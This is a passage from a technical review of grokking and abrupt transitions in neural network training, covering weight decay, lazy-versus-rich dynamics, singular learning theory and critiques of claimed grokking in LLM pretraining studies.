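The main problem for the efficiency account is that grokking also occurs without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an alternative that does not depend on weight decay. A network can sometimes fit its training data while its weights barely move. Its output $f$ for input $x$ then stays close to

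$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ is the initial weights. This is lazy training. The gradients $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ act as a fixed set of random features, and the network learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. On this account, a network groks if it first fits the training data with unsuitable fixed features and later learns better ones.

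Kumar and colleagues tested this with a small MLP on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weights grew during training, so a fall in their overall size can't have been the cause. Because they used plain gradient descent, their result also rules out the suggestion that grokking comes from instabilities in adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

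They then multiplied the network's output by a constant, $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, small changes to the weights change the output a lot, so the network can fit the data without changing its features. The delay grew when they raised $\alpha$ and disappeared when they lowered it. They got similar results on handwritten digits and on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attributed these effects to the size of the weights. Large initial weights also make training lazier, so Kumar and colleagues argue that laziness is the underlying cause.

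The account is less certain for transformers. Changing $\alpha$ also changes the size of the weight updates, and Kumar and colleagues correct for this by dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that this correction works for squared error and plain gradient descent, but not for the loss and optimiser that transformers normally use. In their transformer, increasing $\alpha$ delays grokking with the correction but speeds it up when the learning rate stays fixed. Its features also change throughout training.

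*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a network's internal representations improve slowly but continuously. Its final layer remains biased towards the training examples until the representations are good enough to generalise. A sudden switch from fixed to changing features therefore looks doubtful, at least in transformers. The long circuit-formation phase in the addition network is consistent with the more modest claim that fitting is fast and learning useful features is slow.

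### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their transformer without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Grokking occurred with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, but not with an L1 penalty. In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, an L1 penalty produced clearer modules, so a penalty that encourages separate modules does not necessarily encourage a general method.

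The failure to grok without weight decay may have been partly numerical. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that rounding errors in the softmax function can halt learning before a network generalises. When softmax was replaced with a more stable function, both MLPs and transformers grokked common tasks without regularisation, and without the usual rapid drop in the size of their weights.

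*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also reports an MLP that learns modular addition without weight decay. The MLP was trained on 80% of the pairs, though, and networks with that much data often generalise with little delay anyway.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, one weak but perfectly reliable feature equal to $\varepsilon y$, and many features of pure noise. The noise features happen to correlate with the training labels, so the model quickly uses them to fit most of the training examples. It learns the reliable feature much more slowly because $\varepsilon$ is small. This difference in speed produces grokking even without weight decay.

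Weight decay can even prevent generalisation in this model. The reliable feature's final contribution to the output is

$$\theta_* = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right),$$

where $q$ is roughly the share of the variation in the labels that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, $q$ is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, then $\lambda/(\varepsilon q) = 1$, and the model ends up ignoring the only useful feature. In simulations with these values, it never grokked, but it did with weaker weight decay or none.

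This model has no circuit like the one for modular addition, because the useful feature is already present in the input. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) even found grokking in linear regression, and induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a new circuit has formed.

Weight decay still strongly affects grokking in the usual experiments. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that it is the dominant control, but is useful only within a narrow range. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Some memorised, some generalised, some learned the training examples and then lost them, and some never fitted them. However, the study counts any run with high final accuracy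 on both training and held-out examples as grokking, whether or not generalisation was delayed.

Some evidence also suggests that weight decay sets the length of the delay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses linear models in which some directions in weight space affect held-out predictions but not training ones. Once the model has fitted its training data, only weight decay acts on these directions, so it determines how quickly the model generalises. The delay in modular addition scales as this analysis predicts.

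*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that weight decay removes leftover noise and leaves a few clean waves, which supports the cleanup part of Nanda and colleagues' account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the rival accounts by proposing that weight decay can trigger or speed up the move away from lazy training. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Grokking requires a quick way to fit the training data and a slower route to a solution that generalises. Weight decay is one common reason a network takes the slower route, but not the only one.

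### When grokking appears and disappears

Grokking occurs between the settings where a model never generalises and those where it generalises straight away. The table shows how the outcome changes with the amount of data in Nanda and colleagues' experiments on addition, and with the output scale $\alpha$ in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on fitting a polynomial.

| What varies | Poor generalisation | Delayed generalisation | Little or no delay |
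|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in training, modulo 113 | 10–20% | 30–50% | 60% or more |
| Share of pairs in training, modulo 401 | 5–10% | None found | 20–30% |
| Output scale $\alpha$ | Extremely large | Large | Small |

The runs that failed to generalise from 10–20% of the pairs lasted only 40,000 epochs. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs with 12–16% of the pairs eventually generalised, but only after millions of epochs. Nanda and colleagues found no setting that produced a delay between memorising and generalising for a modulus of 401. Even 20% of the pairs for that modulus is more than 32,000, which probably makes memorising too inefficient from the start.

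Several changes to the network or its training can remove or shorten the delay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists smaller initial weights, larger target values and smaller outputs, all of which make training less lazy. In Singh, Misra and Orvieto's transformers, rescaling the MLP's input shortened the delay most. Rescaling only the inputs that determine where attention goes lengthened the delay, and those networks did not generalise within 10,000 epochs.

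Single runs are unreliable evidence of such effects. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three apparent findings about a tiny transformer, including that training on a GPU suppresses grokking. All three disappeared when the experimenters repeated the runs with more random seeds.

At a more basic level, grokking needs a limited training set because a network that sees only new examples can't do well on its training data by memorising it, so no gap can open between training and test performance. This also bears on claims of grokking in large-scale pretraining. Nanda and colleagues showed the effect with a transformer trained to predict repeated sequences of random tokens. With new sequences at every step, induction heads formed and the loss dropped suddenly, but the training and test losses fell together. The same kind of network grokked when it had only 512 sequences to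 train on.

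## How smooth training can produce sudden change

Each training step changes a model's weights only slightly, but the loss can stay almost flat for thousands of steps and then fall quickly. This can happen with ordinary data and an ordinary optimiser, even in a model with only two weights, if neither weight is useful without the other.

### A product of two weights

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $u = ab$, and training has to bring $u$ to a target $s$. With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps gives

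$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor, so if both start near zero, both barely move. If they start equal, they stay equal, which means that $a^2 = b^2 = u$ and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u(s-u).$$

At first, $u$ grows exponentially from a tiny value. It then rises quickly and slows down near the target. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation and solved it. The time that $u$ takes to go from $u_0$ to $u_f$ is

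$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u_f\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u_f)}.$$

For $s=1$ and a starting value of 0.0001, reaching half the target takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9{,}999 \approx 4.6$ units of time, where the unit depends on the learning rate. The table compares this with a smaller starting value, a single weight, and a product of three equal weights.

| What has to reach the target | Starting value | Time to reach 50% | Time from 10% to 90% |
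|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Product of two weights | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Product of two weights | 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Product of three weights | 0.0001 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

A single weight $w$ follows $dw/dt = s-w$. It learns fastest at the very start, so it has no plateau.

The main rise takes exactly as long for the product of two weights as for the single weight. The product's curve looks abrupt only because a long wait precedes the rise. Starting from a smaller value doubles the wait but doesn't speed up the rise, so the rise takes up a smaller share of the run.

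But $u$ grows throughout the wait. In the run that starts at 0.0001, it increases more than fiftyfold in the first two units of time, while the loss falls by only about 1%. A researcher who tracked the logarithm of $u$ would see steady progress.

The same reasoning applies to a two-part circuit if $a$ and $b$ represent how well each part works. If $b$ is fixed at 1 from the start, the equation for $a$ becomes that of a single weight and the plateau disappears. This matches the clamping experiments on induction heads, where the loss fell smoothly once Singh and colleagues supplied the parts that copying depended on. An induction head has three such parts, and the last row of the table shows how much a third factor can lengthen the plateau.

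The model can also produce a series of steps. In the networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, $s$ is the strength of a relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data, and the networks learn stronger relationships sooner. With a starting value of 0.0001, a relationship of strength 1 is half learned at time 4.6, and one of strength 0.25 at time 15.6. A network learning both would therefore improve, pause and improve again.

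These solutions are exact only for linear networks with uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights. Simulations from small random weights came close to them, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. The model explains a plateau in the training loss, as happens with induction heads, but it has no held-out examples, so it can't explain the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking.

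### Fit against effective complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a different reason for sudden change. It describes a Bayesian learner. Such a learner doesn't settle on one set of weights, but gives every possible set a probability that depends on how well it predicts the $n$ examples seen so far. A group of similar solutions gets a total probability proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the group's free energy:

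$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n .$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per example and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity that describes how precisely the weights must be set. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then $V(\varepsilon)$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ for small $\varepsilon$.

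For example, if the loss depends on one weight as $w^2$, the acceptable range for $w$ is $\pm\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, it is flatter near its minimum, so the range is $\pm\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, so a network with millions of weights can have a low effective complexity.

The first term of $F$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only logarithmically, so more data favours a better fit over a simpler solution. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a $\lambda$ that is higher by 20. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution's first term is lower by $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ and its second is higher by $20 \ln 10{,}000 \approx 184$, so the simple solution dominates. With 40,000 examples, these differences are 400 and about 212, so the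 complex solution dominates. The differences are equal at roughly 20,000 examples.

The switch is fast because probability depends exponentially on $F$. In this case, about 1,000 further examples near the balance point shift the odds from 99:1 in favour of the simple solution to 99:1 against it. The trade-off resembles the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, except that solutions are penalised for how precise their weights have to be instead of how large they are.

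### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLPs. At each checkpoint, they repeatedly nudged the weights at random while pulling them towards low loss and back towards the checkpoint. They then compared the average loss of these nearby weights with the loss at the checkpoint itself:

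$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint's weights, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours low loss. If many neighbouring weights work almost as well, the average loss stays close to the checkpoint's and the estimate is low.

They divided training at the points where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling, without using any knowledge of circuits. They then looked for changes inside the model.

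| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed, and $\lambda$ fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

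Most of these stages match recognisable changes, which is good evidence that $\lambda$ measures something real. Other random seeds gave similar stages. There were also signs of hidden preparation in the second stage, when the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream.

But the boundaries mark pauses in the curve, so they don't show that the changes between them were abrupt. The induction stage took 8,500 steps, as long as all the earlier training. $\lambda$ also fell while previous-token heads developed, which doesn't match the theory's standard transition, where loss falls as complexity rises. A solution that became simpler at the same loss would also have a lower free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet fully accounts for such stages. Although the paper's title includes the word "drives",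 they leave it to future work to establish that changes in $\lambda$ cause changes in the model.

### How the heads diverge

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed individual heads in the same kind of model. They varied one head's weights at a time and held the rest of the network fixed, which gave a separate curve for each head.

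The curves start out similar and gradually diverge. A clustering algorithm grouped them by shape, and the groups matched the head types that the researchers had identified from behaviour. Besides previous-token and induction heads, these included current-token heads, which attend to their own position, and multigram heads, which memorise common token sequences, sometimes with gaps. Second-layer heads with higher $\lambda$ had generally memorised more sequences than those with lower $\lambda$, which followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

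The researchers then estimated $\lambda$ on computer code alone. The model's two induction heads had almost identical values on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Removing that head mainly harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which suggests that it had partly specialised in code.

Some first-layer multigram heads at first predicted simple sequences themselves, then switched to passing information to second-layer heads that handled more complicated ones. For instance, by the end of training, a second-layer head that closes brackets depended on the first-layer heads when brackets were nested, but hardly at all when they weren't.

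This is a detailed picture of gradual specialisation, although only in a small model without MLPs. The estimates also have a weak theoretical basis, because $\lambda$ describes a local minimum of the loss and a model in the middle of training is probably not at one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads by $\lambda$ more than the values themselves. The tests that removed heads are better evidence of what each head does.

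### Sample size and training time

The free-energy formula describes how a Bayesian learner changes as it sees more examples, so even perfect estimates of $\lambda$ might not predict what gradient descent does. Gradient descent follows a single path through the space of weights and is not guaranteed to find the solution with the lowest free energy.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem in a network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network's solutions form regular polygons when drawn on a plane. The pentagon represents five features and leaves out the sixth, while the hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 compared with 0.069) but a higher $\lambda$ (8.5 compared with 7).

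The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled weights according to their Bayesian probabilities, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. They then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, more than enough to favour the hexagon, and never saw it make the switch. A barrier of high loss between the two solutions could explain this, because gradient descent has to cross the barrier, while a Bayesian learner can compare the two solutions without crossing it.

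Gradient descent did make other sudden moves between solutions, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated $\lambda$. Chen, Lau and colleagues therefore propose a weaker connection, in which every sudden change in training has a matching Bayesian transition, but some Bayesian transitions never happen in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the changes they saw and is inconclusive for two. The falling $\lambda$ in the small language model is a problem for this proposal too, because Bayesian transitions should normally raise $\lambda$.

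In pretraining, the number of examples and the training time grow together, so their effects are hard to separate. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated them by training a small version of BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text and measured how well its best head picked out grammatical links between words. Such heads emerged sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes. Since each dataset had its own full run, the amount of data evidently has an effect separate from that of training time.

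They also analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. Its behaviour depends on $\alpha = N/D$, where $N$ is the number of training sequences and $D$ is the length of the token vectors. In the limit where $N$ and $D$ go to infinity at a fixed ratio, the test error has a true singularity at a critical $\alpha$, where the heads begin to align with different hidden features. If the features differ in strength, there can be several critical values, with stronger features needing less data. With little data and weak regularisation, heads can also differ because each has fitted different noise, so different attention patterns aren't enough to show useful specialisation.

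This is the clearest case of head specialisation as a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Catteau and colleagues show how the critical values correspond to when specialised heads emerge during training in the same model. The result comes from a standard method in statistical physics that relies on an unproven assumption here, although simulations with $D = 2{,}000$ agree with the result. The resemblance to BERT is only qualitative. They varied the amount of data for only one size of BERT, so they could not check whether the change gets sharper in larger models.

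### Does the change sharpen with size?

Physicists use that check to test for a true phase transition. A steep curve from one system isn't enough to establish one, since even training a product of two weights can give a steep curve.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to transformers learning modular addition. They took the modulus $p$ as the system's size and the share of number pairs used for training as the equivalent of temperature. To describe the network's state, they measured how far the variation in its internal representations was concentrated in a few directions:

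$$m = \log\frac{\text{variance in the top five directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}} .$$

A high $m$ means the representations have become more organised, as they do when a network learns to add using a few waves. For each combination of modulus and training share, the experiment used 50 networks trained from different random seeds, and $m$ was averaged over the last part of training. Three comparisons followed.

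First, the change from low to high $m$ became steeper as the modulus increased. Second, they calculated a quantity that depends on the shape of the spread of $m$ across seeds, but not on its scale:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. At a true transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes should cross at the same place. They crossed at a training share of about 0.39 in the main experiment and 0.42 in a follow-up with larger moduli and more closely spaced shares.

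Third, the differences between seeds should keep growing with size at a true transition but level off at a smooth change. A formula for continued growth fitted better than one for levelling off, by 11.4 in the main experiment and 16.8 in the follow-up on a standard scale for comparing models, where a difference above 10 usually counts as strong evidence. The type of transition remains unclear. Some results for the two largest moduli suggest a jump between two distinct states, like boiling, but the networks near the boundary did not divide into two groups.

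This is much better evidence than a steep curve, but it has limits. The moduli range only from 53 to 397, the network's size never changes, and Bi and colleagues compared continued growth with just one formula for levelling off. The training budget could also affect the result, because runs with larger moduli had far less training per example. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples, which is about 18,000 passes through 40% of the pairs for a modulus of 53 but only 325 for a modulus of 397. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, 20–30% of the pairs were enough for a modulus of 401, so a boundary near 40% can't be a property of the task alone.

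The experiment varies the amount of training data and examines the networks' state at the end of training. The results support a sharp boundary between networks that organise their representations and networks that don't, at least within this training budget. They do not show that the sudden rise in test accuracy during a run is a phase transition in time.

Wang's study follows eight networks, with 81 to 2,001 weights, through training and measures how the largest cascade of gradient changes grows with network size. The exponent of that growth rises from 0.90 before the networks learn the task to 1.20 afterwards, but the rise is continuous, and the task has only four examples, all of them used for training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compared transformers closer to language-model scale, with 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights. It tested only three strengths of weight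 decay across these sizes, which the paper describes as too few for a full finite-size analysis.

The evidence from language models does not meet the test. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes one model with 3.6 million weights, trained to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. Several measures of its vocabulary changed together as its output went from fragments to real words. The change is visible on a linear time axis, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the change would sharpen with size.

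Hong and Hong chose continuous measures because all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, a problem that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had identified. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its tokens are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 59%. Continuous measures remove this illusion, but researchers still need to compare sizes.

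Studies of induction heads cover models of many sizes, but they have mostly compared when the heads appear. A finite-size test would have to measure how long the change takes at each size, with several random seeds and closely spaced checkpoints. Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart for this. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as size. Bi and colleagues object to using the number of weights, because changing it changes the kind of model under study. In the theory of Catteau and colleagues, the token vectors and the dataset must grow together.

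## Whether pretraining shows grokking

Grokking needs a limited training set that the network can fit early. Pretraining normally has no such set, because the model sees most of the text only once. Each batch's loss is calculated before the model learns from that batch, so in a single pass the training loss already measures performance on new text.

The mixture-of-experts model OLMoE is typical in how little it repeats its training text. *OLMoE* reports a dataset of 4.06 trillion tokens and a training run of 5.13 trillion, or about 1.3 passes, with the data reshuffled for each pass. The first pass ended at roughly step 970,000 of 1.2 million. Duplicated web pages add some repetition, but far less than the 110,000 passes in Power and colleagues' division experiment.

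Three research groups have looked for an equivalent of grokking anyway. Each had to choose substitutes for the fitted training examples and the held-out ones.

### Delayed benchmark gains in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten OLMoE checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million. They compared loss on passages of pretraining text with accuracy on benchmark questions in maths, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

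They count a passage as memorised from step $t^*$ if its loss $\ell$ is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ and close to its final value at every checkpoint from then on:

$$\ell(\theta_t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell(\theta_t)-\ell(\theta_T)| \le 0.05 \quad\text{for all } t \ge t^* .$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model at step $t$ and $\theta_T$ is the last checkpoint. They chose $\varepsilon$ separately for each domain so that 20–25% of passages would meet this rule before the end. Benchmark accuracy began to improve steadily only after many passages had met it, and maths and code required many more passages than the other two domains.

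They then grouped the maths passages by the step at which each counted as memorised, and the maths questions by the step from which the model answered each reliably. An algorithm paired passage groups with question groups by similarity of meaning. The table shows the four pairs in *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the conference version of the study. The last column uses the ratio of tokens to steps from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), another study of OLMoE.

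| Passages memorised from step | Matched questions answered reliably from step | Delay in steps | Delay in tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 0.5 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 1.5 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 1.6 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 2.0 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because different groups of text and questions go through it at different times.

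"Memorised" is a misleading word for these passages. By step 5,000, OLMoE had trained on about 21 billion tokens, or 0.5% of its text. If low-loss passages were spread evenly through the shuffled text, the model had not yet seen about 99.5% of the passages it had supposedly memorised by then. Even at step 370,000, it had not seen about 62% of the text. The commonsense passages came from a collection of books, but OLMoE's listed sources include no such collection, so the model may never have trained on many of these passages.

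The threshold is also lenient. For the chemistry passages, the researchers tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 means the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 22%, whereas a model that could recite the passage would assign it nearly 100%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a passage can meet their rule before the model has trained on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. If so, the delay is between predicting maths text and answering maths questions, which are both kinds of generalisation.

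The grouping method also determines the shape of the curves. A passage joins the group for a given step only if its loss stays level from that step onwards, so every group's loss curve has a plateau. Because a question joins only if the model's answers to it become reliable at that step, every group's accuracy curve has a jump, even if overall accuracy rises evenly.

Only the pairing could reveal a real delay, and the four pairs shown use the four earliest groups of passages, so most questions are bound to be learned later. If both sides had a group at every checkpoint, the delays across a complete one-to-one pairing would have to add up to zero, so some late groups of passages would be paired with questions the model had already learned to answer. However, the delay grows from one row to the next, which random pairing would not tend to produce, so the algorithm may well have matched easier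 passages with easier questions. Differences in difficulty could explain that match without the model switching from memorising to a general method.

Finally, Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it. For maths, the fine-tuning was three passes over a set of worked problems. A later checkpoint could therefore score higher because it had learned more in pretraining, because it learned more from the fine-tuning, or both.

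### More similar routes through the experts

To explain the delay, Li and colleagues examined which experts OLMoE uses for each passage. In each layer, they ranked the experts by average routing weight and selected from the top until the selected experts accounted for 70% of the total weight. A passage's pathway is the list of experts selected in each layer.

The first measure is the edit distance between two pathways, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of experts into the other. For example, if a layer uses experts 3, 1 and 5 for one passage and 3, 5 and 2 for another, the distance is 2, because deleting expert 1 and adding expert 2 at the end turns the first list into the second.

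The second measure, pathway consistency, concerns how smoothly a single passage's routing changes between layers. The router has a vector for each expert. Averaging these vectors, weighted by how much the passage uses each expert, gives one vector $e_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure for a model with $L$ layers is

$$C = 1-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{\cos(e_\ell,e_{\ell+1})}{\max_{\ell}\cos(e_\ell,e_{\ell+1})}.$$

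After a group of passages counts as memorised, the edit distance between its pathways falls, most steeply in the early layers, although it rises in the last layer. Passages of the same kind therefore come to use more similar sets of experts while their loss is level. The change is small, as the average distance across all four domains stays between about 525 and 555 edits, a range of less than 6%. The distance between maths and code pathways has no steady trend. Changes in routing at a stable loss could also be ordinary turnover, which Zhou and colleagues found among OLMoE's neurons throughout pretraining.

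The consistency result is harder to interpret because the formula, as printed, gives a higher value when routing is less smooth, but Li and colleagues treat an increase as evidence of smoother routing. Unless they reversed the sign in their calculations, the finding is the opposite of what they claim.

Both measures correlate strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of at least 0.92 in every domain. However, the calculation leaves out checkpoints from before accuracy began to rise steadily. The rank correlations for maths are all multiples of 0.1054, as four checkpoints with one tie would produce. With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

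A smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million weights, had similar correlations without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the link between routing and accuracy. This check did not test the delays. Li and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting simpler routing with better generalisation, but it assumes that the router stays fixed, so it cannot explain why routing changes.

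### Grammar examples with familiar and unfamiliar phrases

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise the OLMoE study for having no held-out set and for fine-tuning its models before testing them. They made a substitute for a held-out set from BLiMP, the benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

From each sentence in a pair, they extracted a critical phrase that contains the grammatical contrast and the words needed to judge it. For the pair "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the critical phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase appears word for word in the text the model trained on, and as unexposed otherwise.

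They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The lag is the number of steps from when the exposed group reaches 80% accuracy to when the unexposed group does. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for three training runs of the 60-million-weight model.

| Grammatical pattern | Lag in steps | p-value |
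|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.087 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.682, 0.911, 0.706 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 0.001 in all three |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 2 | 300, 900, threshold not reached | 0.001 in both |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 |
| "There is" with verbs such as *seem* | 500, 400, 400 | 0.024, 0.030, 0.002 |

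To calculate the p-values, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided each set's examples into two groups of the original sizes 1,000 times and counted how often the lag was at least as long as the real one. Group size alone doesn't explain most of the lags. Exposed examples were also generally ahead in the other two model sizes.

The researchers excluded 46 of BLiMP's 67 sets of examples because the models did well on them too early or never reached 80%. They excluded others because the phrase was hard to isolate, there were too few exposed examples, or the unexposed group never reached 80%. Six sets remained. They then dropped the one with no lag and reported delayed generalisation across five grammatical phenomena, but it would be fairer to report it in five out of six.

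The random-split test also doesn't control for how common the words in each phrase are. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words than those that don't, and models handle common words more easily whether or not they have seen the exact phrase. Researchers could compare phrases with equally common words or, better, remove a random half of the phrases from the training text and retrain the model.

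Exposure also covers the whole run, so an example counts as exposed at step 500 even if its phrase first occurs at step 1,900.

Even a lag caused by exposure would not show that the mechanism changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy rises by 5 percentage points every 100 steps in both groups, and that familiarity puts the exposed group 20 points ahead. The exposed group will reach 80% accuracy 400 steps earlier, although the model learns in the same way throughout.

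A change of mechanism is still plausible. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia learns the frequencies of adjacent tokens early, so a model might first store "this sketch" as a common pair and later learn that singular nouns follow *this*. To support that account, researchers would have to show that the model's early correct answers depend on different components from its later ones.

Muckatira and colleagues measured internal changes but did not intervene on them. The largest change in attention is in a third-layer head, whose average attention from the noun to the determiner rises by 0.81 between steps 100 and 700. This may just be a previous-token head, since the determiner comes directly before the noun. The head's attention to the relevant earlier word also rises for three of the other four patterns. A previous-token head could help the model recall stored pairs as well as apply a rule.

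The training loss also falls throughout the run, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, so the model is still learning to predict ordinary text when the unexposed examples catch up. In Power and colleagues' division run, by contrast, the network had fitted nearly all its training examples long before it began to generalise. The grammar study therefore shows that the model tends to learn familiar phrases first, but not that it finishes fitting them before it generalises.

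### Copying random tokens

Copying is a more interesting case for grokking because the delay follows a period in which the training loss is nearly level. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. Each test prompt contains 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model has to supply that sequence's last six tokens.

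The training loss levels off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy stays low until 10 billion and surges at about 15 billion. Lv and colleagues give several further reasons for comparing this with grokking:

- Copying develops after about 38,000 updates whether the batch is half the usual size, the usual size or double, so it depends on the number of updates and not on the number of tokens.
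- A higher learning rate makes copying develop sooner.
- Induction heads form in the shallower layers first and the deeper layers later, and earlier research had found that deeper circuits form after grokking.
- Switching off 10% of attention links at random during training brings the surge forward from 15 to 10 billion tokens. Weight decay raises the final accuracy, although they do not report that it brings the surge forward.

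The first comparison is weak because it involves batch size, whereas the delay in the original grokking experiments depended strongly on the size of a fixed training set. The result also differs from Aoyama and colleagues' law for induction heads, which predicts about 40% fewer updates when the batch size quadruples. This may be because the law predicts when a head's specialised attention starts, while Lv and colleagues test whether the whole model copies reliably.

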